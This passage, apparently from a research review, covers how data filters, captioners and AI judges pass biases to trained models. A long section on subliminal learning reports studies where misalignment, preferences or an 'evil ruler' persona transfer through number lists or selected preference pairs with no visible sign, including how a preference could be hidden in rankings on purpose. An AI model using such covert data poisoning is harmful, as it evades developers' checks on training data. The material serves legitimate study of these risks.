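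Schools in richer, more urban and more educated areas got higher scores, but the separate effects were small. The average score was 1 percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered far more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The comparison of schools didn't adjust for subject, so part of the gap between them may come from what the students chose to write about.

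The filter's scores were also only weakly related to other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. For essays from an English-language exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score much better than the examiner's grade did.

*Data Caricatures* (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 public datasets. Its classifier found African American Language in 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, a drop of about 97%. Of the 16 automated filters the researchers tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than text associated with white Americans.

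The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Human annotators who checked the texts the classifier selected in another dataset agreed with fewer than half of its choices. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a good filter should remove. The tests of individual filters also suggest a drop, but they too started from texts a classifier had selected.

### Image filtering by CLIP

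Many image datasets include a picture only if CLIP scores it as a match for its accompanying text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited this step on 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. The usual threshold keeps the best-matching 30% of pairs.

CLIP was trained on English text, and 48% of the English pairs passed. English made up about 36% of the original collection, so by these figures it would make up about 57% of what remained. Pairs from stock-photo sites passed most often. Pairs from non-Western websites passed less often, as did pairs whose text contained words such as "lesbian" and "transgender".

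Among images with a single face, filtering increased the surplus of men over women from 42% to 64%. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already smaller. Race didn't follow this pattern. White faces were the majority, but images that CLIP grouped with Asian faces passed least often, followed by white, Latino and Black faces.

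These differences don't prove that CLIP treats identical pictures differently depending on who is in them. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, some groups may appear more often on websites with accurate descriptions, and those image-text pairs ought to pass the filter. The data shifts in either case, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

### Toxicity and safety labels

Filtering by quality score doesn't remove most harmful text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that a large share of the sentences flagged by toxicity filters survived the quality filters. Developers therefore add separate labels for toxicity or safety, which introduce their own biases.

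*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters for training data with three safety models that developers normally use to screen chatbot conversations. The figures below cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.

| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
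| Llama Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

All three safety models flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often, even though the models come from developers on different continents. This may be because more of those sentences were sexual. The word list, which responds only to particular words, also flagged them more often. The same explanation may apply to the audit's most extreme result. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and the word list flagged 99.3%, while two toxicity classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%.

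Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the figure isn't an error rate for the filters in ordinary use.

Instead of removing text, a developer can show such labels to the student, for example by starting every document with a marker for toxic or clean text. The student learns what kind of text follows each marker, and the developer then prompts the deployed model with the clean one. Labelling errors change what the student associates with each marker. If the classifier often labelled a harmless dialect as toxic, the student would learn to avoid that dialect after the clean marker, even though it could still understand it.

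### What changes in the student

Experiments that change only the filter and measure more than benchmark scores appear to be rare. Penedo and colleagues report one of the clearest, although they present it as a check on coverage. They used perplexity to measure how well their models predicted different kinds of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

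| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on sport and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets associated with white Americans | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets associated with African Americans | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The filter made the student better at academic text and worse at informal text. Perplexity roughly doubled on the first group of tweets and rose 2.3 times on the second, which was in African American English. Most of the increase therefore came from losing casual writing in general, and a smaller part was specific to African American English. This is good evidence of transfer, because the models differed only in their training data. But perplexity measures how familiar the student is with a way of writing, so the result doesn't show how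 the student would treat a person who writes that way.

Filtering can also reduce what a student model knows about other cultures. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which keeping only English image-text pairs weakened models' cultural understanding and their performance for poorer groups, but raised their scores on Western-centred benchmarks. A developer who used those benchmarks to choose the filter would have seen only an improvement. Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which removing toxic text made models produce less unsafe text but also lowered their benchmark scores.

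There is less evidence about attitudes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) removed discussions of AI from the training text and tested the models for misaligned behaviour and personality traits. Removing the discussions made little further difference when the developers had also added stories of AI behaving well.

Models' political attitudes may depend more on the web itself than on the filter. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with those of the models trained on it. But datasets with different filtering had similar positions. Left-leaning documents were 1.77 times as common as right-leaning ones in Olmo 3's main web mixture, and 1.66 times as common in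 its later, more heavily filtered mixture. Because the study compared finished datasets, it can't rule out an effect from any individual filter.

Strict filtering may also become less useful as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), a model with a billion parameters, given enough training, predicted text better when trained on the unfiltered web than on any filtered version. Smaller models and shorter training runs still benefited from filtering.

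None of these experiments changed the labelling model while keeping everything else the same. *Repetition over Diversity* considered Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B before choosing Llama to score its German pages. Training one student on the pages selected with each model's scores, then comparing the students' knowledge and opinions, would show how much that choice matters.

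## Traits that pass through labels with no visible sign

An auditor can look in the labels for a preference for long answers or a missing species name. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data with no visible sign of it. Most of the evidence comes from distillation, where the student copies text that another model wrote. In 2026, researchers also began to test whether a judge's choices or scores can have the same effect on a student that never sees the judge's text.

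### How lists of numbers carry a preference

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining replies. This student was never given the instruction, yet it became much more likely to favour owls when asked about animals. The results were similar for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. Students trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers also became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

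The researchers read many examples and had language models search the data for the traits, but neither method found them reliably. Lists of numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained some general hint of an animal, the Qwen2.5 student should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

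Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ that gives it the trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in output. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jδ. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. Multiplying this by δ shows how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

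δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|².

The dot product of the student's update and the teacher's can't be negative, whatever the input is about, so even training on numbers tends to pull the student towards the teacher. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own Jacobian and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem covers only a single small step by a student that imitates its teacher's outputs. A judge gives the student no outputs to imitate, so the theorem doesn't show whether a judge's labels could have the same effect.

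In the owl experiment, an instruction changed the teacher's behaviour without changing its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that such an instruction acts roughly like a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to reproduce this direction. For some animals, including raccoons and giraffes, adding the direction did not make the model favour the animal, and those preferences did not transfer to the student either.

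Another explanation is that biases pass through rare points in a text where teachers with different biases would continue differently. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested this with teachers that favoured a certain letter in multiple-choice answers. The bias passed to students in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Leaving those points out of one Qwen model's training reduced the shift to a quarter of its size, which was within the range of chance.

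### Why results differ between experiments

The same data can have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number lists written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to love cats. When training could change all the weights freely, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the weights can change, it did so 87% of the time under the tightest restriction.

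An earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. It also found the effect noisy, sensitive to small changes in the surrounding text, and present in only some open models. Feng and colleagues reject the conclusion about LoRA because students trained without it also acquired the preference strongly when given 500,000 different lists. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists 40 times worked much less well than using new ones. Feng and colleagues reported each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen rather than what a typical developer should expect.

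It now appears that traits can pass between a teacher and student with different base models, contrary to the original finding. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with different architectures. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer through numbers between different base models.

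Traits may pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In experiments called phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours, for instance, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and filters remove the answers that refer to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers can still acquire the preference. According to research cited by Feng and colleagues, these answers contain faint clues in their meaning, which people and AI judges can often identify. This kind of transfer is therefore less mysterious than the owl result, and a better filter might prevent some of it.

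Students can also acquire more than a single preference. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters in words answered unrelated requests, and a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student's liking for similar things tended to rise along with the teacher's preference, so a test limited to owls could miss part of the change.

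### A judge that only ranks lists

In all these experiments, the teacher wrote the student's training text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had the student write the text and limited the biased model to ranking it. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five number lists for each prompt. Another copy served as the judge and calculated a score for each list:

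score = log P(list | "you love cats") − log P(list | neutral instruction).

P is the probability that the judge itself would write the list. If the instruction to love cats made a list twice as probable, the list scored log 2, or about 0.69. The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. The student wrote the lists without any instruction about cats, so only the ranking could contain the preference.

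The researchers trained one student on these pairs, another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a control student on pairs that a neutral judge had ranked. All three then chose a favourite from five animals, and the researchers compared the probability each student gave to the target animal. The table shows the differences in points after DPO.

| Target animal | Original labels, compared with control | Swapped labels, compared with control | Total effect | Total effect after a second round |
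|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

The swap is good evidence that the labels carried the preference for cats and lions, because the two students learned from the same lists and moved in opposite directions. The effect for pandas was close to zero. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge's preference for pandas was weaker from the start. They had chosen all three animals because the judge already showed a measurable preference for them, so an animal picked at random might show a weaker effect.

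In the second round, the trained students wrote new lists and the judge ranked them. The traits strengthened only in students that imitated the chosen lists without learning from the rejected ones, although the paper's abstract states that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds. In these students, the total effect for lions, for example, rose from 2.26 to 3.72. Under DPO, where the effects had been much larger for cats and lions, the total fell for all three animals.

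Developers ordinarily ask a judge which answer is better, whereas this experiment scored each answer by how much an instruction about cats changed its probability. Subtracting the neutral score removes nearly all of a judge's opinion, because the biased and neutral judges share it, and leaves little except the planted preference. The experiment therefore shows that someone could hide a preference in rankings on purpose, but it is weaker evidence that this happens by accident.

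Magistrali and colleagues also tried a more conventional judge, which saw two lists and chose the one that better reflected its "inner preferences". They compared students trained on its choices with students trained on the swapped choices, and measured how often the student trained on the original choices gave the target animal a higher probability. If the labels had no effect, this should happen on around 50% of questions. With a judge that had only the instruction, it happened on 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the labels seem to have pushed students away from the judge's animal. With judges that had also been fine-tuned to like the animal, the figure rose to 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

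### Hidden traits in ordinary preference data

The same kind of subtraction also works on answers about real topics. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) took existing preference pairs and calculated how much an instruction, such as to always reply in Spanish, increased a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. They kept the pairs with the largest increases and trained a student on them without the instruction. The student replied in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Other selections gave students a liking for an animal or the persona of an evil ruler.

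Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain this as the sum of many small associations. An instruction to love owls will make one of two answers about cooking very slightly more probable relative to the other, even though neither has anything to do with owls. In an unselected collection of pairs, these associations point in different directions and mostly cancel. Selecting the pairs that lean the same way turns associations too faint to notice in any one pair into a systematic error.

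The selected pairs also affected students from other model families, unlike most number lists. The lecture notes attribute this to different models representing the relations between texts in roughly similar ways. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that such data can give a student the intended trait and introduced a method that recovered descriptions of the trait from the data.

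A quality filter also keeps the highest-scoring part of a collection, so it could in principle make a similar selection by accident. But Aden-Ali and colleagues chose their pairs for leaning towards a particular trait, while a quality filter scores something like educational value. The pairs or pages it favours would have to lean towards the same unrelated trait by chance.

Raising β, the strength of the penalty that keeps a student close to its starting point, should limit visible biases, as calculated earlier, but it strengthened a hidden preference in an experiment by Feng and colleagues. They trained students on pairs selected for a hidden love of owls. The students barely acquired the preference at a β of 0.02, and raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a penalty favours simple changes to the model, and that a liking for one animal is a simple change.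 If this holds more widely, a developer who raises β to limit a judge's visible tastes could strengthen hidden ones.

### Scores without a neutral judge

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the subtraction, which they estimate would have removed 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect in their experiments. Their students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that had been either instructed or further trained to favour one animal. The students learned through GRPO, with eight attempts at each prompt.

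This is closer to normal training, but the judge scored the student's list by the log-probability it gave to that list, rather than rating its quality as a judge of chat answers like Olmo 3's would. The paper overstates the similarity when it describes its setting as the most common form of reinforcement learning for language models.

A student's animal preferences can drift during training for reasons unrelated to the judge. Kim and Choi therefore ran each experiment twice from the same starting weights and prompts, with judges that preferred different animals. They measured the student's preference margin, which is its log-probability for one animal's name minus its log-probability for the other's, averaged over 40 questions. Transfer, written S, is half the difference between the margin's changes in the two runs.

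One comparison between elephants and tigers shows why the second run was needed. The margin moved towards elephants by 0.312 under the elephant judge and by 0.263 under the tiger judge. Only half the difference between these shifts, about 0.024, counts as transfer, though the 0.312 shift alone would have looked like clear evidence of it.

The researchers tested combinations of two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, 48 in total. They excluded two combinations because the students wrote too few valid lists, and ran each of the others with 8 to 28 pairs of students. They established transfer in 17 combinations, always towards the judge's animal, and an 18th narrowly missed the threshold. In six of the 17, the lists contained only numbers. A more cautious statistical correction left 10 combinations, still too many to attribute to chance. In the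 others, transfer may have been absent or too small to detect.

### Four stages between the judge and the answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour, and a preference can be lost at any stage. Emission, in which the judge's animal affects its scores, happened in nearly every cell. Judges scoring invented words favoured those that shared letters with their animal's name, while judges scoring numbers slightly favoured larger or smaller ones.

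Absorption depends on whether the favoured lists are ones that also move the student towards the animal. For the first training step, the expected transfer is approximately

S ≈ η Σ d(c) · k(c),

where the sum runs over the student's lists and η is again the step size. For each list c, d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' scores after GRPO has standardized them. The other term, k(c), measures how closely making that list more probable is tied to preferring the first animal over the second. If the judges disagree mainly about lists with a k near zero, the sum is small however strong their preferences are. If they favour lists with a negative k, the student moves away from the judge's animal.

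Transfer happens as these steps accumulate over training. The formula becomes less reliable as the student changes, because a list that once moved the student towards elephants may later move it away. In the last stage, behaviour, the shift either affects the student's answers or remains a small change in probabilities.

Much of the effect seems to come from the animal's name being in the judge's instruction, whatever attitude goes with it, so the judge may not be passing on a preference in the usual sense. Changing "You love elephants" to "You hate elephants" left most of the judge's leanings about number size in place. In six cells where the researchers trained students under different wordings, transfer occurred in five with "love", three with "hate" and two when the instruction only mentioned having read about the animal.

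To test what caused the transfer, Kim and Choi scored every list with both judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and the difference between them. When they trained students on the average alone in two of the cells, transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before. The design largely guaranteed this result, since two runs with the same reward should not differ systematically. But it confirms that the paired comparison was measuring the judges' influence, and that the difference between their scores was enough to produce the effect, even though it made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

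The effects on animal preferences were small. In one example, S was 0.035, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two names differed by a factor of about 1.07 between the students. If one student were evenly split between the two animals, the other would favour one of them by 51.7% to 48.3%. The researchers also sampled answers in 12 cells. The choice of animal seemed to shift in two of them, but neither result was statistically convincing given the number of tests.

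### Judges from another model

Changing the judge had a much clearer effect. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 cells where a Llama student learned from a Qwen judge or a Qwen student from a Llama judge. They also detected none in 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, even though some were from the student's own family. The other judges' scores still reflected their assigned animals, but favoured different lists from the ones that affected this student.

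The tests with other judges used eight pairs of students per cell, fewer than many of the main tests, so they could have missed weak effects. But when the researchers pooled all the cells and compared matching runs, transfer was clearly stronger from the student's own base model than from the other model family. A developer's choice of judge may therefore matter more than the judge's preference, at least when the text is meaningless.

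### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that would give a developer more reason to worry. They instructed some judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and their counterparts to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Afterwards, the researchers asked about each student's own style, using 40 pairs of students for each combination. The table shows which way the main measure of preference had moved by the end of training, where the change was statistically significant.

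| Student and text | Rude or polite | Harsh or gentle | Persuasive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | none | none | none |
| Llama, numbers | none | none | towards the judge |
| Qwen, invented words | none at the end, but towards the judge earlier | towards the judge | towards the judge |
| Qwen, numbers | away from the judge | towards the judge | away from the judge |

Unlike most of the animal preferences, some of these traits also changed the probabilities of complete answers. In three of the Qwen cells, the student's answers about itself shifted towards the judge's trait, but the choices implied by those probabilities shifted by at most one percentage point. In two other cells, the implied choices moved away from the judge's trait by a similar amount. In one of the first three cells, rudeness carried by numbers, the main measure moved away from the judge's trait.

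The paper calls this a safety risk because the trait appears neither in the grading instructions nor in the student's text. However, the researchers measured how the student described itself, not how it treated users. A model that is slightly more likely to call itself harsh may not write harsher replies.

### Numerical labels for pictures

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) tested labels for images, though the labels were text that the student learned to copy. The researchers trained one teacher to choose pictures of a certain animal and a control teacher to choose evenly. Both teachers then labelled each of a set of pictures of geometric shapes with eight numbers, from a range set by the number of shapes. For four shapes, any eight numbers from 25 to 49 were correct. The researchers kept only pictures that both teachers had labelled correctly,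 then trained one student on each teacher's numbers.

The strongest result was for pandas. When offered six animal pictures, the student of the teacher that preferred pandas chose the panda 40.42% of the time, compared with 30.50% for the control student. That result came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model whose teachers always wrote the most probable number. When the teachers sampled their numbers more randomly, the gap shrank to 1.58 percentage points. Preferences about faces, such as for hats or beards, produced smaller gaps of 1.33 to 3.50 points in another Qwen model, and most of these could have been due to chance.

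The student's wording also became more like the teacher's. When the teacher that favoured pandas and both students chose the same picture and explained why, the teacher's own student shared more vocabulary with the teacher than the control student did (14.45 against 8.82 on a scale of 0 to 100). The researchers removed the animals' names before comparing the explanations.

These labels could carry a preference because the task left the teacher free to choose among many correct answers. If the task had been only to count the shapes, both teachers would have given identical labels for the pictures that were kept, and the students could not have differed systematically. Hatami and colleagues did not test captions, but a caption leaves far more freedom than eight numbers do, so checking captions for accuracy would not rule out this kind of transfer.

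A preference acquired from numbers can also affect image generation. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used students trained on number lists as the text encoder, the part of an image generator that interprets the prompt. The generator then drew the student's favoured animal more often than it did with the original encoder, but a student's favoured colour or style did not appear more often.

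### Human raters from four countries

People don't share weights with the models they train, so the theorem gives no reason to expect their unrelated opinions to pass through neutral labels. Those opinions might still pass through subtler habits in how people choose between responses, and one small experiment tested this. The experimenters collected preference labels from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only conversations that weren't about values or controversial subjects. For each country, they trained a separate copy of a very small Qwen model with DPO on about 600 pairs. They then compared the models' answers to international survey questions with each country's public opinion.

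None of the four models was reliably closer to its own raters' country than to the others. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on American and British labels were about 0.02 closer to their own countries, and the Chilean and Mexican ones were slightly further from theirs, but all four differences could have been chance. The American and British models differed slightly in style, for instance in how often they used colons and question marks, but a classifier used to tell their writing apart was right only 53% of the time.

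The experiment used so few labels and such a small student that it could easily have missed a weak effect. Its result doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that partisan labels change a model's politics, because those labels were directly about political questions.

### How closely real training resembles the experiments

The experiments with judges' labels and scores used students of 1 to 7 billion parameters and judges that the researchers had deliberately biased. A commercial judge has many mild preferences rather than one very strong preference for elephants, and its effect on a much larger student is unknown. The judges for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 came from other developers, so they are more like the judges from a different model family, with which Kim and Choi detected no transfer. A developer that trains a model on scores from a copy of the same base model is closer to the conditions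 in which transfer occurred.

The kind of subliminal learning that works through number lists is an unlikely explanation for Tulu 3's shift towards GPT-4o's brands, described earlier, because the two models don't share a base model. Faint associations in ordinary text are a better candidate, since Aden-Ali and colleagues found that these can affect models from different families. Testing this would require two versions of the judge that differ only in the brands they favour, with one student trained on each version's labels.

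## Testing for a labeller's influence and reducing it

The most direct way to find out what a labelling model passes on is to swap it for another and keep everything else the same. Two models label the same pictures or answers with the same instructions. The developer then trains several copies of one student model on each set of labels and compares the two groups. Copies within a group differ only in their random seed, which determines things such as the order of the training examples, so the variation within each group shows how large a difference chance alone could produce.

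The comparison should include behaviour the labels did not cover. Two judges that rank coding answers may produce students that code equally well but recommend different brands or discuss politics differently, which a coding test would not detect.

*AIR* (2025), a study of preference data, comes close to this design. It used either Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen2.5 72B to score eight answers to each prompt from 0 to 9, then compared the resulting students on benchmarks. The benchmark results show which judge's labels work better, but not whether the students acquired different tastes or opinions.

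### Confounds and costs

Two labelling models rarely differ in only one respect. One may write longer captions, and the i1 experiments showed that caption length alone changes an image generator. One may also be more accurate, so the models trained on its labels could differ because they learned more, not because they picked up its preferences. To control for these differences, developers can set a fixed length for captions, or adjust two judges' thresholds so that both accept the same number of answers, as Yue and Vance did. They should also drop any item that either model declined to label.

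Shared ancestry is harder to rule out. The student in *AIR* was built on Llama 3.1 8B, and one of the two judges was also a Llama model. If that judge had the stronger effect, the reason could be its preferences or its shared ancestry with the student. Running the swap on both a Llama student and a Qwen student would help to separate these explanations. A difference caused by the judges' preferences should appear in both students, whereas shared ancestry should make each judge's effect stronger on the student from its own family.

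The main expense is training enough students to detect a difference. Suppose that the scores of students trained on identical labels have a standard deviation of 2 points on some measure. A developer then needs about 17 students per labeller for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between labellers at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 4-point difference takes about six students per labeller.

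*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* reports that one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million captions took 15,360 hours of chip time. Thirty-four such runs would occupy 1,000 chips for about three weeks. Small students need far less compute, which is how Yue and Vance could do 814 runs, but labels may not affect a small student as they would a large one. Kim and Choi's formula for the first training step might help detect some hidden transfer before training begins.

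### Why agreement with human labels is a poor safeguard

Developers often check a labelling model by measuring how well it agrees with people. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), writing about educational research in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, point out that raters can agree with one another and share the same misconception. If everyone treats raised hands as the sign of an engaged pupil, the labels will be consistent, but a model trained on them will overlook pupils who pay attention quietly. Using one AI model to check another carries a similar risk. Thomas and colleagues recommend also testing whether systems trained on the labels improve learning.

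A high agreement rate can hide errors that lean in one direction, as it can with the AI judges of chat answers. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) gave four models five prompts for labelling 2,459 YouTube replies to satirical and ordinary news videos. One task was to decide whether a reply was rational. The three larger models agreed with the human labels on 84% or 85% of replies with every prompt.

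Despite this, most combinations of model and prompt gave significantly wrong estimates of how many replies were rational. The human labels showed no significant link between satire and rational replies, but every combination showed more rational replies to satire, and most differed significantly from the human result. The exceptions all used a prompt based on another study's instructions. One of them used a small Llama model and agreed with the human labels on only 45% of replies.

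Stolwijk and colleagues simulated annotators with 85% accuracy and random errors. The real models' errors overlapped much more than the simulated ones. All the models labelled an easy fifth of the replies correctly, but on the rest they agreed with one another more than with people. Choosing the model with the best F1 score would not have helped avoid bias, because F1 had no significant relation to bias across all five concepts in the study. For rationality, a higher F1 went with more bias, but this pattern comes from only four models and may not hold generally.

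A much larger study reached a similar conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where human annotators agreed closely.

Baumann and colleagues found that the choice of prompt explained very little of the risk. Stolwijk and colleagues also found that rewording a prompt mattered much less than changing the model, but the prompt based on other instructions shifted the results considerably. Developers should therefore probably worry more about how a prompt defines a label than about the prompt's exact wording. Neither study trained a student model on the labels.

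### Correcting an estimate with human labels

A small set of human labels can correct a statistic calculated from machine labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call their method prediction-powered inference, and for an average it takes one line:

corrected average = machine average over all items − average machine error on the checked items.

Suppose a captioning model describes 100,000 pictures of workers and calls 62% of the workers men. People then check a random sample of 400 pictures. The model called 63% of the workers in the sample men, but the people judged only 53% to be men. The model's figure for the sample is 10 percentage points too high, so subtracting 10 points from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 52% for the full set.

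If the captioner wrongly wrote "man" for 12% of the checked workers and "woman" for 2%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the estimate. The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 53%, with an interval of 4.9 points either side. The machine labels narrow the interval because the captioner's errors vary less from picture to picture than the workers' gender does.

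How many human labels the method saves depends on how accurate the machine labels are. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 449 human labels without the method and 189 with it. In an analysis of health insurance, the number fell only from 6,653 to 5,569. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can give wider confidence intervals than human labels alone when the machine labels are inaccurate, so it adds a weight that reduces the influence of poor machine labels.

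*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces a related method, design-based supervised learning. It also works for regressions, and it lets researchers check some kinds of item more often than others, provided they know each item's probability of being checked. In one test, a model labelled posts as misinformation or not with 78% accuracy. Confidence intervals based on its labels alone should have contained the true share of misinformation 95% of the time, but did so only 0.6% of the time. When the method was applied with 100 human labels, the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time.

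These corrections can make real effects harder to detect. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, the corrections brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

A more basic limitation for developers is that a corrected statistic leaves the training set unchanged. In the example, the developer now knows that about 52% of the workers are men, but the captions still call 62% of them men, and the student will learn from those captions. Design-based supervised learning does give every item a corrected value:

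corrected value = m + (h − m)/π for checked items, and m for the rest.

Here m is the machine's label, h is the human label and π is the probability that a human checks the item, which is 0.004 in the example. If 1 stands for a man and 0 for a woman, a checked image of a woman whom the captioner called a man gets a value of 1 − 250, or −249. Such values average out correctly over the whole collection, but a student model can't learn from a caption of −249. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit tasks that need a label for each document.

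A developer could instead correct the training loss by adding the difference between the loss on human labels and the loss on machine labels for the checked items. Angelopoulos and colleagues do something similar for regressions, but their proofs don't cover neural networks. A large student might also memorize the few hundred human labels, which have so much weight in the corrected loss.

Statistical correction is more useful for measuring the effect of swapping labellers than for reducing a labeller's influence. An AI judge can score all the students' answers while people score a random sample, as in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). The corrected averages are unbiased even if the judge is biased. To change what the student learns, developers have to change the labels or how training uses them, for example by mixing original web text into captions or correcting a reward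 model's scores.

### Panels of judges

Because a panel removes only the errors its members don't share, its value depends on how far their errors overlap. The finding mentioned earlier, that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Kohli compared the verdicts of judges from seven model families with the majority view of 100 people on each question. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

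k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation on the main task was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges joined, the total could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, if the correlation stayed the same.

Kohli repeated the test on other tasks, including RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers. The panel never did meaningfully better than its best member.

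| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same, with other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which answer is better (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Using judges from different model families added little independence. Errors correlated almost as strongly between families (0.39) as within them (0.44), and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. When all nine judges agreed on the main task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. In many of these unanimous mistakes, the judges saw a contradiction where people saw none. More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped.

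A panel can still be a sensible choice, because a developer without correct labels can't tell which judge is best. Kohli cites earlier research in which panels of smaller models did better than a single large judge. But that research measured accuracy, and an accurate panel can pass on a shared bias, as the five-judge majority did in Yue and Vance's experiment.

### Training a captioner to invent less

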